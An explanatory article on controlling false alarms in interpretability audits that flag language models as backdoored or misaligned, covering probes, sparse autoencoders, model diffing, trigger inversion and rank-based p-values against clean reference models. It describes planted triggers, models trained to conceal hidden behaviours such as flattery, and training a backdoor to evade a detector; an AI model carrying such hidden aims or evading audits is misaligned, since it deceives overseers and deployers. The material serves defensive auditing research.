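# Controlling false alarms when interpretability audits flag a model as anomalous

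## Audits that look inside a model, and what a false alarm is

An interpretability audit examines a trained AI model using the model's internal numbers as evidence, alongside or instead of its answers. In a language model, these numbers are the weights, the fixed parameters that training produced, and the activations, the temporary values the model computes while processing a particular text. An auditor with access to either can look for signs that someone tampered with the model, or that training left it with an aim its developers did not intend, even if nothing the model has written so far reveals this. Researchers call such methods white-box. Black-box methods use only prompts and the model's replies.

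A backdoor is behaviour that someone put into a model to appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small one. The model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Ordinary testing would miss this because nobody would think to type the phrase.

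Misalignment is a broader term that covers aims or dispositions a model's developers did not want, with or without a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the models not to admit to them. Some weaknesses arise without anyone planting them. For example, a model may learn from ordinary data to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls these weaknesses natural trojans.

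A clean model is one whose training history shows no sign of an implanted backdoor or hidden aim. An audit raises a false alarm when it flags a clean model. False alarms are easy to produce because every auditing tool gives some score to every model, including clean ones, and neural networks are so large and irregular that a patient auditor will find something odd in almost any of them. A high score for a suspect model therefore means little until auditors know what clean models score.

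### The instruments

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. The auditor collects activations from texts of two labelled kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one kind and low for the other. The sum for a new text is then its deception score. Probes take little compute and leave the model unchanged, but their accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new case resembles the training cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites values of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on held-out cases of strategic deception. It also cites a mean of 0.376 across four models, which is worse than chance, on material outside the probe's domain after reinforcement learning (training by reward)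 that did not target the probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Researchers call the entries features, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call them "seemingly interpretable". The qualifier is needed because a feature's label is somebody's guess about what it responds to. For their audits, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 generic prompts through each model and took the 50 most active features at each token (a word or piece of a word). They discarded the positions where the features had no common theme and gave the remaining features to an investigator agent, itself a language model, but the features helped the agent very little.

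Other instruments need a second model for comparison. Many models are fine-tunes, meaning base models trained further on narrower data. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's gives exactly what the extra training changed. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary (49,152 in one model) by how strongly this weight difference acts on it. The raw ranking is nearly useless because most of what it measures comes from the base model and would be the same with or without a backdoor. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base gave rankings that correlated at 0.78. Without other clean fine-tunes for comparison, the method recovered nothing, but when Khilar measured how far each token's score was from the average of a few clean fine-tunes, part of the real trigger ranked first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors.

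Trigger inversion is a search for an input that makes the model misbehave. The auditor decides what misbehaviour would look like from outside, such as output that suddenly becomes very predictable, and has a program try inputs until one produces it. There are far too many possible phrases to try them all, so much of the work is in narrowing the search. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. It then ranks pieces of those fragments by how strongly they capture the model's attention and how much they reduce the randomness of its output. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, especially as models grew, though it takes a lot of computation.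 Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models for which reference sets existed. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that most of the earlier detectors it reviews can be set up only if the defender already has models known to be clean, and often models known to be poisoned as well.

The last instrument, model diffing, compares the activations of two models on the same texts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The averages revealed what the training was about. For example, those from a model trained on false facts about baking cakes yielded the word "culinary". A more elaborate method, the crosscoder, learns one list of features for two models jointly, and the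 auditor then picks out the features that only one of them has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extended this method to pairs of models with different architectures.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) replaced the single comparison model with a panel of four. They explained as much of a new model's activations as they could with features learned from the panel, then studied the remainder. In each of six runs with a planted objective, the top-ranked feature in the remainder was the planted one.

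These recoveries are impressive, but a trace of cake baking is not evidence of harm. Every fine-tuned model differs from its base, and comparing their activations detects harmless differences as readily as harmful ones.

### One suspect and nineteen references

Suppose a company wants to use a fine-tuned model, the suspect, from an outside supplier. The auditor has the base model and obtains 19 other fine-tunes of it whose training is documented well enough to count them as clean. These are reference models, which show what audit scores look like when nothing is wrong. The auditor applies one sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to all 20 fine-tunes, and scores each feature by how much more active it is in the fine-tune than in the base on a fixed set of texts. That width is ordinary; *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used autoencoders of that size at every layer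 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The result is a table of 327,680 scores, with 16,384 columns and 20 rows, only one of which belongs to the suspect.

We start with a single column, for a feature the auditor chose before looking at any scores. The score in that column is the test statistic, the single number an audit computes for a model and compares with the references. In this example, the suspect scores 7.1 and the references range from 2.0 to 6.4. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the suspect came out of the same kind of training as the clean models. The null distribution is the spread of the test statistic when that hypothesis is true, and the 19 reference scores are a small sample of it.

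If the null hypothesis holds and the suspect is exchangeable with the references, the suspect is no more likely than any other model to have the highest of the 20 scores. Exchangeable means that swapping the suspect with any one reference would leave the joint distribution unchanged. The suspect's chance of coming first is then 1 in 20, so the p-value is 0.05. If two references had scored above 7.1, the suspect would have come third, with a p-value of 3/20, or 0.15. In general, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that a p-value is at or below any given level is at most that level, so a p-value of 0.05 or lower occurs no more than one time in 20.

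A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the suspect has a 95% chance of containing a backdoor, because that chance also depends on how common backdoors are among the models that reach the auditor. Rejecting the null hypothesis does not establish that there is a backdoor either, since a model fine-tuned only on harmless data, such as cake recipes, might also score 7.1. The p-value is also valid only for the one column that the auditor picked beforehand. An auditor who checks all 16,384 columns and reports the most unusual one has run a different test, because in a table that wide any row will stand out in some column.

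Two further quantities describe an audit procedure over many models. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the procedure flags. Power is the share of backdoored or misaligned models that it flags. If an auditor tries a procedure on 200 clean models and flags 10, and on 50 backdoored models and flags 30, the observed false-alarm rate is 5% and the observed power is 60%. A stricter threshold lowers both, sometimes very unequally. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an example, although it covers turns and runs of AI agents rather than whole models. A linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, however, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 18.9%.

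A study can measure an audit's power carefully without measuring its false alarm rate. In *AuditBench*, the investigator agent with the best set of tools identified the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs, where a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. All 56 target models have a hidden behaviour, so there is no corresponding figure for clean models. An agent told to name ten candidates would presumably name ten for a clean model too.

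### Who audits, and what a mistake costs

Outside auditors began working inside the leading AI companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI systems, were getting nearly the same access as the company's own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to text quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers are responsible for analyzing model internals. Outsiders may not see all the evidence behind a verdict, because under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information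 and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. A stated error rate is more useful to readers who cannot inspect the evidence themselves.

A false alarm can lead a developer to discard a sound model. Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't repair them, so the main recourse for a flagged model is to discard it, as the trade outlet AI News noted in its report on the scanner. Losing a small fine-tune from a public repository is a nuisance, but discarding a frontier model could mean abandoning a very expensive training run. After a few such mistakes, developers would start to ignore flags.

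An audit that wrongly clears a model leaves the fault in place and assures people that there is none. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI system that monitors a network for intruders. An attacker who has poisoned its training data with a trigger can get past it whenever the traffic contains that trigger.

How much trouble a false alarm causes also depends on what the audit reports along with the flag. If the report includes a candidate trigger, the auditor can enter the phrase, with suitable precautions, and see how the model responds. Khilar expects that confirming a backdoor from one recovered token would take minutes. A report that some feature related to deception is unusually active can't be checked as quickly, so the auditor has to rely much more on the error rate of the statistical test.

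### Why brain imaging is the comparison

Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Scanning is expensive, and many studies have covered only a few dozen people or fewer. Like the auditor's table, the resulting table has few rows and many columns, so researchers are tempted to search all the columns and publish the one that stands out. False alarms in the field are well documented, including one in which a dead salmon's brain appeared to respond to photographs. The field also has standard corrections, which researchers have tested on scans where they knew there was nothing to find.

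Auditing models differs from brain imaging in two ways. An auditor who needs more clean models can train them, though this costs money, and knows what went into each one, which is impossible with people. An attacker can also make a model look ordinary to the audit, whereas no one does this to a volunteer's brain. When Khilar added the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer recovered the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Such an attack destroys the audit's statistical power but doesn't change its false-alarm rate, which concerns only clean models. The imaging methods for controlling false alarms therefore have a better chance of carrying over than any estimate of how much an audit will catch.

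## The comparison a claim needs: random network, same model or clean models

In the worked example, the suspect's score of 7.1 was unusual compared with the scores of 19 clean fine-tunes. Comparing it with the scores of networks with random weights, for example, would have given a different p-value. A result is significant only against a particular null hypothesis, so a reader of an audit report that calls a result "significant" needs to know which one the auditor tested. Auditors use four kinds of null hypothesis.

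| Comparison | Where the null distribution comes from | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised network | The same analysis, run on copies of the network with scrambled weights | Training put some structure there |
| Rest of the same model | Scores of the model's other classes, tokens or components | This part of the model is unlike the others |
| Clean trained models | Scores of models from similar training with nothing planted | This model is unlike normal ones |
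| Injected randomness | Arithmetic on random choices the auditor made | The model has a link to a particular dataset or to another model |

An auditor who suspects a backdoor or a hidden aim usually wants to claim that the model is unlike normal ones, which requires comparing it with clean models. Random-network and same-model comparisons are easier to run or more exact, so auditors may be tempted to base the claim on one of those instead.

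### Randomised networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, make the fullest case for testing interpretability findings against random networks. The title refers to the dead fish whose brain appeared to respond to photographs. They treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A researcher starts with a set of questions about the network, the explanations the method can return, and a measure of error, then picks the explanation with the lowest error on a limited sample of the network's behaviour.

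Such an estimate can go wrong in four ways. The simplest is estimation error, where a different sample of inputs would have led to a different explanation. The second is misspecification, where the method cannot return a good explanation, as when a researcher fits a linear probe to something the network does not represent linearly. High error for even the best candidate suggests misspecification. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a probe can read a concept from the activations and the researcher concludes that the model uses that concept.

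Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the underlying problem and illustrate it with a tiny network. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is yes if either node is. With B switched off, the network still works, so "A does the job" passes the usual test for a circuit (a subnetwork that supposedly carries out a task). "B does the job" passes too, and collecting more inputs will never separate them. Forcing a node to yes can rule them out. If the researcher forces A to yes, the output is always yes, but if only B mattered, the output would still follow the input. Forcing B rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both nodes. A small p-value would not have exposed either wrong explanation, since both reproduce the network's outputs perfectly when no node is forced.

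Their remedy for spurious findings is a hypothesis test. The researcher runs the method on the real network and records a test statistic T, such as probe accuracy. Then the researcher randomises the network B times, reruns the whole method each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks scoring at least T) / (B + 1).

This is the ranking from the nineteen-reference example with randomised networks as the references, and the added 1 counts the real network. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test takes little compute because some kinds of randomisation need no training. The researcher can scramble all the weights or only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or shuffle the probe's training labels. Each method tests a different null hypothesis, and Méloux and colleagues ask authors to report which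 one they used.

They ran the test on three probing tasks with 100 randomised networks each. In the first, linear probes tried to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model, averaged over each text. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But at the 0.05 level, a layer has to outscore at least 96 of the 100 randomised networks, and no layer of the real BERT was statistically distinguishable from them, although the later layers showed a rising trend. A sentiment probe can work on a random network because random weights still give each word its own consistent vector. The average of those vectors carries a good deal of information about which words were in the review, which is enough to classify many reviews.

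The second task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier researchers had found, and only those layers beat the randomised networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any further processing, and it survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add.

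The third task concerned the well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes tried to predict latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, on place names. This time the researchers randomised the transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² near 0.45, meaning the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer with random blocks but rose slightly with the trained ones, and by the final layers the real model was about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. So the model does learn something about geography in its later layers, but much less than the comparison with guessing suggests. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the apparent effect would presumably have been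 much larger, because it would have included what the trained embeddings contribute.

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well a language model could use it to identify the tokens that activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Measuring the range of tokens that activated each feature did separate them. Features in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range, while features of the random networks tended to respond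 to only one token or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They froze those parts at random values, or kept them close to their random starting point, and trained the rest on real activations. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through the autoencoder's features. On artificial data with 3,200 known true features, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model computes.

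### Every clean model passes

Suppose an auditor finds that a probe for deception scores well on the suspect model and that none of 100 randomised copies reaches that score, so p is 0.0099. The auditor infers that the suspect has learned to represent deception, and reports that it is probably misaligned.

The inference about learning is sound, but the one about misalignment isn't. A language model that can follow a detective story or summarise a fraud trial has to represent deception somehow. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, an ordinary production model. They cautioned against making too much of the "mere existence" of such features, since a model can know about lies without telling them.

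If the auditor ran the same test on the 19 clean fine-tunes from the earlier example, each would very probably beat its own 100 randomised copies and also get a p-value of 0.0099, because each has had the same extensive training in human language. As a detector of misalignment, the test would then have a power of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. An auditor who thought beforehand that one model in ten was misaligned should still estimate one in ten after a positive result. Using 999 randomised networks would lower the p-value to 0.001 but wouldn't change that estimate.

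The auditor still needs clean models, even though a misaligned model may score above its randomised copies by a wider margin than a clean model would. The auditor can only tell whether a margin is unusually wide by comparing it with the margins of other trained models.

Randomised networks are still useful for checking the audit method. If a deception probe does equally well on a scrambled network, it may be responding to the vocabulary of the test texts, and the auditor should not cite its results against any model. But this check can't clear a model. BERT did no better than the randomised networks on sentiment, and that is poor evidence that it learned nothing about sentiment.

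### The rest of the same model

Any auditor can compare parts of the suspect model with each other, because tampering presumably leaves most of them untouched. An attacker who wants reviews containing a certain phrase to be classified as "positive" has no reason to interfere with the other categories. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) turns this comparison into a formal test. For a classifier with K classes, the method computes a statistic for each of the K(K−1) ordered pairs of classes, fits a distribution to the pairs that look normal, and checks whether the largest value is too extreme for that distribution. Simpler outlier rules such as Neural Cleanse use the same idea.

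*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models used as classifiers. For each of the K classes, a program searches for short strings of tokens that push texts from the other classes into it, and records a margin that measures how decisively the best strings succeed. Call the largest margin m. The program fits a distribution to the other K−1 margins, and G(m) is the fraction of that distribution below m. The p-value is 1 − G(m)^(K−1), where the exponent accounts for having picked the largest margin. With seven classes, a margin above 99% of the fitted distribution gives a p-value of 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06, just above the 0.05 threshold. The 99% is extrapolated from only six margins, so it depends heavily on which distribution the auditor chose to fit.

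A worse problem than the small number of classes is that the method, in its plain form, flagged all 10 clean models in a seven-topic task and did not identify the attacker's target class in any of the poisoned ones. This happened because ordinary words can also push a model strongly towards one class. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on film reviews without any backdoor, and the tokens that most strongly pushed a review towards "positive" or "negative" included "loves", "masterpiece" and "awful". In a poisoned version, whose trigger was "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" ranked only 830th of about 30,000. When the researchers scored strings of three tokens, the most extreme margin was 0.999 in the poisoned model and 0.9967 in the clean one.

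The p-value is valid only if the classes are exchangeable when there is no backdoor, and they never were. A topic with a distinctive vocabulary stands out even in a clean model, and the test correctly detects the difference. Li and colleagues dealt with this by penalising strings that move the activations in the direction typical of the target class. The penalty raised "seriously" from 830th place to 2nd. On the seven-topic task, the version that searches over actual tokens then flagged 1 of the 10 clean models and identified the right target class in 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned ones.

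That is a large improvement, but the auditor has to choose how heavy the penalty should be. Li and colleagues fine-tune copies of the suspect, some on clean data and some with a known backdoor added, and choose the penalty that best separates the two groups with a false-alarm rate below 10%. The copies fine-tuned on clean data substitute for the clean models that the method assumes the auditor lacks, but they are imperfect substitutes because a copy of a poisoned suspect may still contain the original backdoor. With only two classes, as in the film reviews, there is only one other margin, which is too few to fit a distribution, so the method uses a fixed threshold.

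Researchers who study circuits also draw their comparisons from within one model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random subnetworks of the same model, and separately with the full model. The four circuits previously discovered in trained transformers differed greatly from random subnetworks, but none passed the test of performing as well as the full model. The same circuit can look good or bad depending on the reference distribution, and Shi and colleagues deliberately vary that distribution to make their tests easier or harder. An auditor can do the same, which is a good reason to state the choice before looking at the results.

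### Randomness that the auditor controls

All the comparisons so far depend on an assumption about models or their parts. Auditors can avoid most of these assumptions by supplying the randomness themselves. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for test-set contamination, where a developer trains a model on the questions of a public benchmark and so inflates its score.

Before releasing a multiple-choice benchmark, its makers add some questions containing odd phrases, such as an appeal to trust one's intuition. They pick an answer option at random for each phrase and mark it as the answer to every question containing that phrase, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the benchmark tends to learn these backdoors. One version of Llama 2 gave the planted answer on 9.2% of such questions before training on the test set and on 97.5% after one pass through it.

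To check a model later, the benchmark's makers find the option it chooses most often for each phrase and count how many of these favourites match the options they drew at random. A model that never saw the benchmark may have any habits, such as always answering A when unsure, but its favourites don't depend on the draw. Each therefore has a chance of exactly 1/K of matching, where K is the number of options. With B phrases, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability 1/K.

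The arithmetic is short. With 10 options and 8 phrases, the chance that a clean model matches at least 7 is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 1.4 million. One match or more is unremarkable, with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. In the experiment with these settings, five contaminated models matched 7 or 8 phrases and their clean counterparts matched none or one. A single phrase would have been much weaker evidence, since a clean model matches it one time in ten.

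The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a contaminated model can still be missed. On a dataset of open-ended questions with ten categories of answer, a contaminated Llama 2 matched 2 of 4 phrases, a result that a clean model would equal or beat about 5% of the time. The probability is also over the makers' random draw, which they make only once. Two clean models with the same guessing habits will match the same phrases, so an unlucky draw can produce false alarms for both.

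This method needs no reference models, but its guarantee doesn't extend to hidden aims, because nobody drew the hidden aim from a list known to the auditor. The calculation works because a clean model is independent of a choice the auditor made before training. When an aim arises by accident or is chosen by an attacker, the auditor has made no such choice, so there is nothing for a clean model to match one time in ten. Cheng and colleagues note that their method can't be applied to benchmarks already released without the planted questions, and the same limit applies to an auditor who first sees a model after training. A narrower use does seem possible, in which a data supplier plants phrases in a risky dataset and later tests whether a given model trained on it. A match would be evidence that the model had trained on the data, but the auditor would still have to find out what the model learned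 from it.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, get exact p-values from a different source, the symmetry of neural networks. Their null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights, so neither descends from the other and they share no ancestor. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small computing elements whose numbering is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Neither random initialisation nor standard training methods favour any position, so training was as likely to produce the swapped version as the original.

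The tester therefore makes, for example, 99 copies of the first model with the units shuffled at random, and measures how similar each copy's weights are to those of the second model. If the second model is a fine-tune of the first, unit 5 in one still resembles unit 5 in the other, so the unshuffled original is more similar to the second model than any of the copies are, and the p-value is 0.01. If the models are unrelated, the original is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. A faster variant pairs up the most similar units of the two models and tests whether the pairing follows the numbering, which allows far smaller p-values. Among 21 models with the same architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, starting from its ancestor's weights.

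The p-values are valid whatever data the models trained on, which is useful for testing ancestry but also means the method doesn't detect a model's aims. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts. After 18 billion tokens, the exact tests gave p-values of 0.82, 0.14 and 0.64, correctly classing the models as unrelated even though their training was almost identical. Conversely, a backdoored fine-tune and a harmless fine-tune of the same base model would both give tiny p-values when compared with the base.

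The approach would still fail if the auditor replaced the similarity measure with a measure of misalignment. Shuffling the units leaves behaviour unchanged, so anything computed from the model's behaviour comes out the same for the original and all 99 copies, and the auditor has nothing to rank. Zhu and colleagues could not compute a meaningful p-value for a measure based on the models' outputs for this reason. The tests can still help an auditor check whether a supplier's model descends from the base model that the supplier names.

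### Clean trained models

An auditor who claims that a model is unlike normal ones has to score normal models too. Khilar's detector flags a fine-tune when its most extreme token score exceeds the highest score from clean fine-tunes that were not used to set up the method. General knowledge of deception, distinctive vocabulary and structure inherited from the base model are present in both the clean fine-tunes and the suspect model, so they do not trigger a flag by themselves.

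Li and colleagues object that a defender who had a clean model for the task could simply use that model. The objection is fair for a company that wants one working classifier and would need an equally good one for comparison, but it is weaker for an auditor, whose references need not be good enough to deploy. They have to resemble the suspect model in whatever affects the audit score, and an auditor might produce such references by fine-tuning the same base model on public data, which takes little compute.

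The drawback is that a random draw or the symmetry of the network no longer guarantees exchangeability, so the auditor has to argue for it. That argument can fail because the supplier used different data or a different learning rate, even if the supplier did nothing wrong.

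## Computing a p-value from a set of clean models

An auditor who can defend exchangeability needs no other assumption to compute a valid p-value. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution or be independent. For example, twenty fine-tunes of one base model may all have high scores because they have a lot in common, but the p-value is still valid if this affects the suspect and the references alike.

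### From exchangeability to a rank

Write T₀ for the suspect's score and T₁, …, Tₙ for the scores of the n references. Exchangeability lets the suspect swap places with any reference, and repeated swaps can produce any ordering. Under the null hypothesis, if no two scores are equal, the suspect's rank, counted from the top, therefore takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). The p-value is the rank divided by n + 1, the same formula that Méloux and colleagues use with randomised networks:

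p = (1 + number of references scoring at least T₀) / (n + 1).

A reference model that ties with the suspect counts as evidence against flagging it, which can only raise the p-value. Statisticians call the result a conformal p-value, after conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranks to provide statistical guarantees.

These p-values are multiples of 1/(n + 1). For a test at level a, the chance of flagging a clean suspect is a(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number and divided by n + 1, as *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) sets out. This chance never exceeds a, but it can be well below it. With 18 references instead of 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so a test at the 0.05 level can never flag anything. With 25 references, the test flags a suspect only if it ranks as more anomalous than every reference. This happens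 for 3.8% of clean models, compared with the 5% the auditor was willing to accept.

A permutation test, the standard tool in brain imaging, gives the same number. The researcher shuffles people's group labels many times, recomputes the difference between the groups each time, and counts how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Two groups of ten allow 184,756 labellings. Larger groups allow too many to list, so researchers draw some at random. Jiménez-Mesa, Suckling and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, built null distributions from 1,000 values in a study of 229 healthy people and 188 Alzheimer's patients.

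With one suspect and 19 references, there are only 20 labellings, one for each model that could be labelled the suspect, because reordering the references doesn't create a new labelling. The permutation p-value therefore equals the rank p-value, which is a multiple of 1/20. Shuffling the labels 10,000 times gives a result with more decimal places, but it only estimates this value.

Such a program may also leave the real labelling out of the count. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many published software tools do this, which understates the p-value by about 1/m for m permutations and can produce a p-value of exactly zero. The error is tiny with thousands of permutations, but with 19 reference models it is about 0.05, as large as the test's significance level.

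The audit must also score every model the same way. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) requires that none of the scores have "a privileged role" in the comparison, and it is easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the test statistic is a model's distance from the average of the 19 references. Each reference is included in that average, so it lies a little closer to it than a clean outsider does. The difference hardly matters for one feature, but if the distance sums over many thousands of independent features, a clean suspect would be the farthest from the average almost every time.

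The auditor can fix this by including the suspect in the average, so that all 20 models contribute equally, or by using some references to set the average and ranking the suspect only against the rest. Khilar's detector uses the second method, which leaves fewer references for the ranking. An auditor who has 25 references and uses six for the average has 19 left.

### Prompts are not models

Clean models are harder to obtain than prompts, so an auditor with one clean model and 10,000 prompts may mistakenly treat the prompts as the sample. The auditor runs every prompt through both the clean model and the audited model, compares their average scores with a standard significance test, and gets a very small p-value.

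Suppose the average scores of clean models vary with a standard deviation of 1, and scores within one model vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 5. An average over 10,000 prompts is accurate to about 0.05, so the test can detect differences much smaller than those that usually exist between two clean models. Collecting more prompts therefore makes false alarms more frequent. At the 5% level, the test would declare 38% of pairs of clean models to be different with 100 prompts, and about 92% with 10,000.

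The arithmetic of the test is correct, but its null hypothesis is that these two particular models have the same average score, which the auditor already knew was false. Running thousands of prompts through one model shows how scores vary across prompts, not how they vary across clean models.

Neuroscientists make the same distinction between scanning one person many times and scanning many people. A hundred scans of one volunteer can give a precise picture of that volunteer's brain without showing whether anyone else's is similar. To draw conclusions about people in general, researchers use a random-effects analysis, which treats each person as one observation. The equivalent for an audit is to compute one number per model, using as many prompts as is practical, and then rank the models by that number. Extra prompts make each number less noisy, which can improve power, but n is still the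 number of reference models.

Statistics over inputs are valid when the question is about inputs. In *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, Xian, Wang and colleagues filter the inputs to a model that has a backdoor. They score 1,000 clean inputs and set a threshold that few of them exceed, which limits how often the filter rejects a clean input.

*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls a different error, the share of accepted inputs that contain a trigger. Its filter scores how unusual the model's internal response to each input is. It estimates the probability that each new input is clean by comparing a set of clean inputs with the mixed incoming batch. It then accepts inputs, starting with those most likely to be clean, and stops before the expected share of triggered inputs among those accepted reaches a chosen limit.

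Hu and colleagues tested the SAFER filter on batches in which 20% of inputs were triggered, with a 10% limit on the share of triggered inputs among those accepted. Accepting everything would give a share of 20%, and an older filter, STRIP, gave 18–20%. On two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, SAFER mostly stayed under the limit, and its worst result was 11.7%. Small overshoots do not contradict the theory, which guarantees the limit only as the numbers of clean and incoming inputs grow. The limit does not bound the false alarm rate. In one setting, 6.4% of accepted inputs were triggered, but the filter rejected about 31% of the clean inputs.

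Readers of such papers have to check which error the guarantee covers. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the rank formula above to image-caption pairs in a training set, but its null hypothesis is that the pair is poisoned, so the error it controls is letting a poisoned pair through.

An auditor cannot use any of these methods to determine whether the model itself is clean. Hu and colleagues put a backdoor into every model they tested, so they had no clean model for comparison, and testing more inputs would not have provided one.

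### Z-scores from a few references

A p-value based on rank ignores how far the suspect's score is from the references' scores. If all 19 references score below 7.1, a suspect that scores 7.1 and one that scores 71 both get a p-value of 0.05. An auditor with few references may therefore prefer a z-score, which is the suspect's score minus the references' mean, divided by the references' standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, a z-score above 3 has a probability of 0.13%, which looks like far stronger evidence than a rank among so few references could provide.

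This figure is badly wrong with five references. An auditor cannot check the threshold of 3 by computing z-scores for those five models, because when a score is one of the n values used to compute the mean and standard deviation, its z-score cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 for n = 5. A clean model from outside the five can score higher. Even if the scores are normally distributed, its z-score exceeds 1.79 about 9% of the time and 3 about 2.6% of the time. The latter is about 19 times the rate given by the normal curve.

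Neuropsychologists met this problem when they compared one patient with a small group of healthy people, and Crawford and Howell's t-test corrects it. With x for the case's score, and M and s for the mean and standard deviation of n controls, the test computes

t = (x − M) / (s √((n + 1)/n))

and looks the result up in a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the estimated mean, and the t-distribution's heavier tails allow for error in the standard deviation. For five controls and a z of 3, t is 2.74 and the one-sided p-value is 0.026. With 19 controls, the same z gives about 0.0045, still more than three times the normal figure.

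A similar-looking t-test that divides by s/√n, the standard error of the mean, is much worse. It tests whether the average clean model scores below x, and about half of all clean models score above that average. With 19 references and a 5% level, this test would flag about 35% of clean models. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five methods based on the t-distribution and found that three were really the same test, with false-positive rates even higher than those of a plain z-score.

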